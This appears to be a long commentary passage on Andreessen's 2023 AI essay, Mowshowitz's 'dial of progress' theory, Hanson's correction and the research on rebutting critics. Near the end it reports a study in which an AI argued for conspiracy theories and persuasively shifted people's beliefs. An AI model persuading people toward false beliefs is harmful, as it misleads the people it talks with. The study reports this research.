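Commenters on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter were mostly friendly to the theory. One had held a different theory, that Cowen wanted to draw attention to AI risk without looking like a doomer and to push the doomers into finding better arguments. Someone replied that if Cowen wanted better arguments, he should have suggested some that made sense, and that the one about car dealers did not.

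A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that both men, and Andreessen especially, were "doing normal motivated reasoning". In the commenter's view, they had settled on their conclusion long before they looked at the arguments in detail, so weak arguments for it seemed good to them. This happens to everyone, and the explanation doesn't require a secret theory of public debate.

If Andreessen simply found his arguments convincing, that would also explain why he included unsound ones. Mowshowitz's single-dial model explains only why he might not care whether an argument is sound. Even if Andreessen cared only about moving the dial, he would have a reason to use good arguments for progress where he could find them, because bad ones are easy for his opponents to attack.

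Which of the two explanations is right also affects whether the trades would appeal to Andreessen. If he privately thinks AI might be dangerous, he has something to gain from quiet work on safety. If he sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary, Mowshowitz is offering him help with a problem he doesn't believe exists.

Several commenters thought Andreessen's record made an explanation unnecessary. One said that he had failed to coherently explain a single use for "Web3", a proposed internet built on cryptocurrency technology, even though his firm had put $7.6 billion into the field by the commenter's figure. If he reasons badly on other subjects too, his essay on AI needs no special theory. Another reader replied that cryptocurrency isn't AI, so the model was never meant to cover it. But the dial is supposed to cover all technology, and someone determined to push it up might well make bad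 arguments for cryptocurrency too. The example is therefore consistent with the model, with the view that Andreessen reasons badly in general, and with the simpler view that investors praise what they have invested in.

Housing would be a better test, since Andreessen has less money at stake in it and Mowshowitz lists it among the things the dial controls. One commenter asked how the model fit with Andreessen being a NIMBY, a person who opposes new building near home. If that description is fair, Andreessen does not push the dial up in every area. The same commenter thought Andreessen was positioning himself to attract start-ups and to reassure his investors, who might worry if he called for regulation.

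Mowshowitz complains of Bulverism, but in his own essay he also assumes the arguments are bad and explains why people make them. He is kinder than Andreessen, who compares his opponents to a cult, and he doesn't claim that the explanation proves AI is dangerous. Still, the essay gives readers who think Andreessen's arguments are sound no reason to change their minds.

### What Andreessen said about his reasons

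Later that month Andreessen discussed his motives with Stratechery's Ben Thompson, and a reader recommended the interview to Mowshowitz as a way to check his theory. Andreessen said that the technology industry has a duty to explain itself. The alarm he complained of in Washington had also reached Brussels, and he felt he couldn't let the resulting demands for new laws continue. So he did write partly to affect politics, as the single-dial model predicts, but so does nearly everyone who writes about policy.

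Thompson came close to asking Andreessen about the dial directly. He listed three reasons Andreessen might have for dismissing the fears: the risk didn't exist, AI was inevitable, or a reasonable middle path was "not doable", as Covid had shown. Andreessen didn't take up the suggestion about the middle path. He answered that he was an engineer and repeated his complaint that the people predicting doom had no testable hypotheses. Thompson later summed up Andreessen's position as a straightforward belief that these people were wrong, and Andreessen did not object.

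He also described developers handling risk by building a technology, testing it and dealing with each problem as it appears. He used a distinction from the economist Thomas Sowell to place himself among people who believe that "the details really matter". This doesn't fit the model, because someone who thinks debate can only go up or down would be unlikely to put so much faith in gradual correction. One could reply that he trusts engineers with details but not politicians.

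His memories of Covid are closer to what Mowshowitz describes. He recalled that commentators first treated concern about the virus as racist, and that by April or May 2020 the political sides had swapped positions, he thought for partisan reasons. He had seen people choose a side before they chose their arguments. But he concluded that responsible adults should calm down and talk seriously about the actual issues, which Mowshowitz was also asking for.

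The passage that best supports Mowshowitz's explanation is about cryptocurrency. Thompson asked whether Andreessen wished his firm had put less of its reputation behind cryptocurrency so that it had more for the argument about AI. Andreessen said it didn't work that way. He said his firm had influence because it was "a hundred percent on the side of innovation", through good years and bad, and that an investor who publicly gave up on a technology would be letting down the founders he had backed. This is a policy of always arguing for the same side, but Andreessen justifies it by loyalty to founders and says nothing about what the public can understand.

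a16z, announcing its podcast about the essay, wrote that Andreessen aimed to dispel fears about risks "both real and imagined". Taken literally, this means he wanted to calm people about real dangers too, which would suit the single-dial model very well. It is a line of promotional copy, however, and he may never have seen it.

None of this rules the model out, because someone arguing purely for effect would not say so in an interview. But if a sincere denial and a tactical one look the same, Mowshowitz needs other evidence that Andreessen disbelieves his own arguments, and he offers none in the essay. The interview makes it seem more likely that Andreessen believes them, partly out of self-interest.

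### Robin Hanson's correction

Hanson appears in the essay a second time, as someone who openly holds the view that Mowshowitz suspects in others. He wants the dial turned all the way up and makes no exception for AI. The original version described him as expecting human extinction, and he objected in the comments. He expected great change among our descendants over the long run, he said, and he asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we are now so different from them. (Another reader replied that those ancestors were *Homo erectus*, and that most people do call them extinct.)

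Mowshowitz replied that he had understood Hanson to expect computer programs to replace people in far less than a million years. But he agreed that he should use language Hanson could accept, apologized for not checking first, and changed the text. He now wrote that Hanson expects machines to replace biological humans and mostly not to share our values, "in a way that I would consider human extinction", and that Hanson regards such machines as our descendants and thinks the alternative is worse. Hanson said "mostly" was still too strong, since he expected only some differences. In later copies, the wording is slightly softer but keeps "mostly": the machines "mostly do not share many of our values".

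As corrected, Hanson's position can be explained without a hidden motive. He finds the descendants acceptable in a future that Mowshowitz would call extinction, so the two disagree about what is worth preserving. The correction also shows how easily Mowshowitz could misdescribe a view, even after discussing it with the man who held it. With Cowen and Andreessen, he was guessing at beliefs they had never stated. He did invite correction, writing that if he was wrong he wanted to know what was really going on.

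### Later uses of the dial

Mowshowitz's idea became simpler as it spread. EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023) describes it as the assumption that "you have to be either pro-technological progress or against it". This makes it sound like an ordinary mistake, whereas Mowshowitz had suggested it was a deliberate strategy. A commenter on a newsletter article about techno-optimism went further, calling it "the dial of progress fallacy".

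Another commenter on that article offered a version that doesn't require anybody to argue in bad faith. This reader thought people are so bad at predicting which inventions will do harm that they do better to encourage all of them. The commenter's example was the early internet, where most of the things that frightened people, such as pornography and foreign competition, turned out to do less harm than features everyone had welcomed. This is a better argument for a single dial than the one Mowshowitz attributes to Cowen and Andreessen. It still has trouble with extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

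In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists stagnation among the enemies of progress and treats existential risk as one of the "zombie ideas" behind a long campaign against growth. *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* (The New Atlantis, 2024), which doesn't mention Mowshowitz, contrasts Andreessen with the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who wants to return to small pre-industrial communities. It pictures Andreessen with a mental dial labeled "Progress" turned up to the maximum, and Kingsnorth with the same dial turned down. The article argues that both men treat modern civilization as one thing moving in one direction, so neither has to say what he wants to build or why.

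The manifesto is good evidence that Andreessen groups the fear of AI with every other objection to growth. But The New Atlantis interprets Andreessen as believing in the dial himself, while Mowshowitz interpreted him as thinking that the public believes in it. The manifesto fits The New Atlantis's interpretation at least as well as Mowshowitz's.

Crawford, whose solutionism Mowshowitz had borrowed, later took part in a friendlier version of the argument. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, he and Clara Collier discuss effective altruism, the movement behind much of the concern about extinction risk, and progress studies, a movement that studies how societies advance. Collier says that both are very interested in how progress can be "steered", which would be impossible if progress were a dial that only goes up and down. The subtitle expresses a hope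 that Andreessen won't read the piece "and polarize everyone again".

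## Is it worth answering a hostile critic in detail?

Mowshowitz had no fixed rule about this. In *AI #15* he told readers that he had deleted his replies to Cowen and Andreessen, argued with Noah Giansiracusa, offered to talk to the AI researcher Andrew Ng "in almost any form, public or private", and announced that he was finished with Mike Solana. The offer to Ng makes sense because Ng had said he didn't understand why AI might cause extinction and had asked whom he should talk to, whereas Solana had said that nearly everyone who claimed to fear it was lying. Andreessen fell between them, since he made arguments but also called his opponents a cult.

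### The case for leaving it alone

A detailed reply usually takes far longer to write than the claim it answers. Andreessen compares AI to a toaster in one sentence, but explaining how a machine that isn't alive can still pursue a goal takes several paragraphs. Mowshowitz was already short of time. In the same issue he said he was falling behind on the week's podcasts, and a glitch had destroyed what he had written about an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

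Mowshowitz stopped answering Solana partly to save effort. After replying to one long passage, he put Solana on his "ok we are done here" list "before it gets repetitive". He would ignore Solana only on AI, except when Solana was "truly on fire and it's funny".

This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but Solana also asked real questions alongside the accusation. He asked how AI might destroy the world and how soon, what governments should do given that China might ignore them, and why the people who signed the CAIS statement were still building the technology. Mowshowitz had already addressed the last question a few sections earlier. He listed the researcher Daniel Eth's theories about why worried people keep working at AI labs, such as the belief that somebody worse would otherwise do it, and added some blunter ones, including "I wanted the money". He could have pointed Solana's readers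 to that list in a sentence.

A reply also shows the original to people who would otherwise have missed it. That is a serious worry when a popular blogger quotes an obscure critic at length, but it hardly applies to Andreessen, who had about 1.2 million Twitter followers.

Mowshowitz's own reason against a detailed reply was that a rebuttal misses the point if the author never meant the arguments to survive scrutiny. If that was true of Andreessen, no reply would have made him withdraw anything. But many readers presumably took his arguments at face value, and a reply could still have been useful to them.

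### The case for answering

One such reader, Antonio García Martínez, asked on Twitter for a serious rebuttal. Patel had already published one, but the request shows that an interested person with a large audience could easily think Andreessen's critics had no answer.

In a discussion included in *AI #15*, Daniel Rubio suggests that the burden of proof falls on whoever is trying to persuade the other person. Amanda Askell broadly agreed, and Mowshowitz called it a good starting point, though he felt something was missing. By this standard, people who want governments to act on extinction risk have to make their case however badly their opponents argue. Andreessen has the same burden, because he was trying to change minds in Washington.

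The best reason for someone like Mowshowitz to answer is that he might find out he is wrong. He wrote in that issue that he would "love love love" to hear better arguments that the risk is very low, so that he could stop worrying and write about the everyday uses of AI. Anyone who means this should read the other side's case carefully, since there may be a good argument among the bad ones. The exchange with García Martínez led Mowshowitz to say what evidence would change his mind, and to concede that he knew of no safe experiment that would all but remove his fear. That concession is useful to both sides, and he might not have made it in an essay about motives.

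At least one person on Mowshowitz's side thought Andreessen's position was worth discussing. Mowshowitz quoted the technology executive Emmett Shear, who considered Andreessen wrong "on the merits of the argument" but thought that "it isn't dangerous stop worrying" was at least coherent. Shear was much more baffled by people who said that AI might well cause extinction and that everyone should relax anyway.

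### Three kinds of reply in June 2023

Patel answered the arguments. Mowshowitz explained the motives, and his essay drew 120 comments on LessWrong, a forum where many people already feared extinction.

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum chose an approach that took less work, asking others for "gut checks and arguments" and collecting the answers. The member hoped to interview or debate Andreessen later. One person who replied thought that both the risks and the benefits of AI were overblown, and disputed Andreessen's claim that AI advisers would reduce bloodshed in war. This person argued that armies win largely by inflicting bloodshed, so more accurate killing of the enemy would more than cancel out the lives saved. Another linked to an article that accused Andreessen of grouping AI with technologies that had turned out to be safe, and then treating their record as evidence about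 AI.

These are good points, and they took very little time to write. But they appeared on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that Andreessen's admirers were unlikely to follow. Nobody knows how many of his readers saw any of the three replies.

### Experiments on rebuttal

Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt ran six online experiments, with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States, to test the effect of answering a "science denier". Participants heard or read the denier arguing against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. Some got no reply to the denier, while others got one from an advocate for science, who gave the facts (a topic rebuttal), exposed the trick in the denier's reasoning (a technique rebuttal), or did both. In one debate, a Mr Miller says that nobody should be expected to take a vaccine unless it is 100 percent safe.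 In a topic rebuttal, the advocate describes the vaccine's safety checks. In a technique rebuttal, the advocate points out that no medical product, not even aspirin, could meet Miller's standard.

The denier did the most harm when nobody replied. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A reply protected attitudes by 0.49 standard deviations and intentions, such as the intention to get vaccinated, by 0.57. Psychologists would usually call these medium-sized effects. Giving the facts helped attitudes by 0.21 and intentions by 0.33, while exposing the denier's technique helped both by 0.31. Combining the two methods had no clear extra benefit.

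The Erfurt researchers found no sign that corrections backfire with a hostile audience, although some earlier research had suggested they can. US conservatives and people who distrusted vaccines seemed to benefit most from the replies, but the researchers treat that result as only suggestive.

The replies reduced the damage, but in five of the six experiments the debate still generally left people with worse attitudes and intentions than before. The researchers therefore say that an advocate should refuse to appear if refusing would get the debate canceled. Mowshowitz didn't have that option, because Andreessen had already published. The experiments also can't show whether a reply spreads the original argument, since every participant had already heard the denier.

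Other research on corrections is less encouraging, or at least more disputed. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies of corrections to false beliefs about science. It found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues challenge that finding in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

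The most striking evidence for detailed engagement comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which fitted its evidence to each person's belief, while a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief fell even among people with deeply entrenched views, which many psychologists would not have expected.

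The journal *Science* published this paper and later warned readers about errors in it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Meagan Phelan explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules for participants inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added extra rows to the public data. The main result seems to hold up. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still found a reduction of about 20 percent. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

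When a chatbot changes people's minds, the content of its replies probably matters more than who seems to be giving them, though few bloggers can reply as patiently or with as many facts. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people, in which the conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories among participants who took the AI for a person. *Just the facts* covers eight variations on the conversation, with 1,297 people, and the effect held up in most of them.

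The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially shift people's beliefs in both directions, and participants rated it as more informative and collaborative when it was promoting the theory. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could reverse the harm. But a detailed, well-informed reply's success in persuading readers doesn't by itself show that its author is right.

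### Do these results apply to Andreessen's essay?

They apply only in part. Questions about vaccine safety and most conspiracy theories have well-established answers, so the experimenters knew which way they wanted people's beliefs to change. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will kill everyone. A reply to Andreessen can show that one of his arguments fails, but there is no settled body of evidence that his conclusion is false. A reader could accept the whole reply and still reasonably expect AI to be safe.

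The Erfurt participants also got the claim and the answer together, whereas someone who read Andreessen's essay on his website had to look for Patel's reply or follow somebody who mentioned it. The measured benefit of answering is therefore probably larger than the benefit of a blog post that most of the original audience never sees.

The conspiracy experiments also differ from a blog post in that the AI could respond to each person's own belief. A line-by-line rebuttal answers every claim, including many that a given reader never found convincing. Mowshowitz came closer to the experimental method when he offered to answer any specific point and García Martínez chose one. He could then focus on the argument that bothered an undecided reader.

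The experiments provide very little evidence about whether a reply could have persuaded Andreessen himself, because their participants could change their minds in a private conversation and lose nothing. Andreessen would have had to take back a famous essay in public while his firm was investing in AI start-ups.

Technique rebuttal carries over to Andreessen's case better than most of this does. His demand for a test that could falsify the fear of extinction resembles Mr Miller's demand for a perfectly safe vaccine, and Mowshowitz's main answer was that hardly any major decision could meet such a standard. The comparison isn't exact, because it is fair to ask someone predicting a catastrophe for evidence, and Mowshowitz rightly gave some. But exposing a bad standard of proof is quick, and the same answer works against many other critics.

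This suggests that Mowshowitz was probably right to delete a draft that answered everything, but wrong if he thought the only alternative was to answer nothing. A few short replies to Andreessen's best arguments, published where Andreessen's readers might see them, would have taken much less work than a full rebuttal and achieved most of the benefit. Mowshowitz's answers to García Martínez were roughly this kind of reply, though they came late.

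### Does explaining motives repeat the fault?

C. S. Lewis didn't object to explaining why people make mistakes, as long as you first show that they are mistaken. Mowshowitz skipped that step in his essay on the dial. He did recommend Patel's reply that week, which partly makes up for this, but a reader who saw only the essay had to take his word that Andreessen was wrong.

His kindness doesn't change the logic, and a kind explanation can be harder to answer than a rude one. If Andreessen had defended his arguments in a reply, someone who believed the theory could have taken the reply as more cheering for progress.

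Mowshowitz also came close to making an accusation that he had said people should rarely make. In *AI #15* he set a "very high bar" for alleging bad faith, which he listed alongside accusing people of "saying things they do not themselves believe". A week later he wrote that he didn't think the people making these arguments considered them valid. He never called this bad faith, and he thought their goals were good, but the term fits fairly well, and his evidence about Andreessen fell far short of the bar he had set.

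Mowshowitz had faced a similar accusation himself. When Solana claimed that the signers were lying to seem important, Mowshowitz complained that "You are responding by calling us liars", when all they wanted was to pass on one important sentence. He attributed a much better motive to Andreessen, whom he thought was exaggerating to save civilization, but he too was accusing an opponent of not meaning what he said.

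Explaining a critic's motives can still be worthwhile when the aim is to make a deal. If Andreessen feared for progress in general, it made sense to offer him help with housing and energy, and Mowshowitz had to guess at his motives to make that offer. His guess would have been better supported if he had asked Andreessen first.

### What happened afterwards

Russ Roberts interviewed both men on EconTalk that summer, though they didn't debate each other. His 80-minute interview with Andreessen, *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), came out on 10 July, and his 97-minute interview with Mowshowitz came out on 7 August. Regular listeners therefore heard the two cases four weeks apart, in interviews by the same host, which is closer to the conditions of the rebuttal experiments than anything that happened on Twitter or LessWrong.

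Ben Thompson of Stratechery once remarked to Andreessen that he seemed to "come and go" in wanting to explain the industry to outsiders. Andreessen agreed, and also agreed that the newsletter he had recently started hadn't lasted long.

His tone became harsher that autumn. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" he lists existential risk among enemy ideas, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This treats people who want to slow AI for safety's sake as culpable. He answered listeners' questions about the manifesto in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), but he was talking with the co-founder of his own firm, who was unlikely to press him on extinction. a16z reposted the episode on New Year's Day 2026.

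By then the firm was also spending heavily on politics. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Andreessen already held these views when Patel and Mowshowitz responded to him in June 2023, and his firm had a financial interest in the outcome, so it would be wrong to blame any of this on how they responded.

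Relations were much better between some of the people around them. In June 2024 Collier and Crawford published their exchange about effective altruism and the progress movement. Crawford denied that there is "a single dial of progress". He thought people could and should steer technology, but complained that he heard far more praise for steering in the abstract than analysis of how to do it in a particular field. Without that analysis, he said, talk of steering quickly turns into a call to slow everything down.

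He then said what he would accept for AI. He wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards, and he wanted stronger defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI caused them. He opposed new agencies with the power to approve AI systems, and any licensing of chips or training runs. Someone worried about extinction may think this is far too little, but people can argue about the list item by item.

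Collier also made concessions. She called the overregulation of nuclear power in the United States a terrible mistake and could easily imagine her own side repeating it with AI. She thought effective altruists were probably misjudging the chance of an AI catastrophe, though she rejected Crawford's suggestion that nobody could sensibly estimate it.

Collier and Crawford weren't hostile critics, and they had chosen to write to each other, so their success doesn't show that Mowshowitz could have had the same conversation with Andreessen. But they understood each other's reasons unusually well. Collier recalled discussing who might fund a study of germ-killing ultraviolet light, which effective altruists like as a defense against engineered pandemics. She had guessed that the progress movement would like it too, because ordinary colds and flu hurt the economy by keeping so many people from work.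 About two days later, Crawford made the same argument in a tweet.
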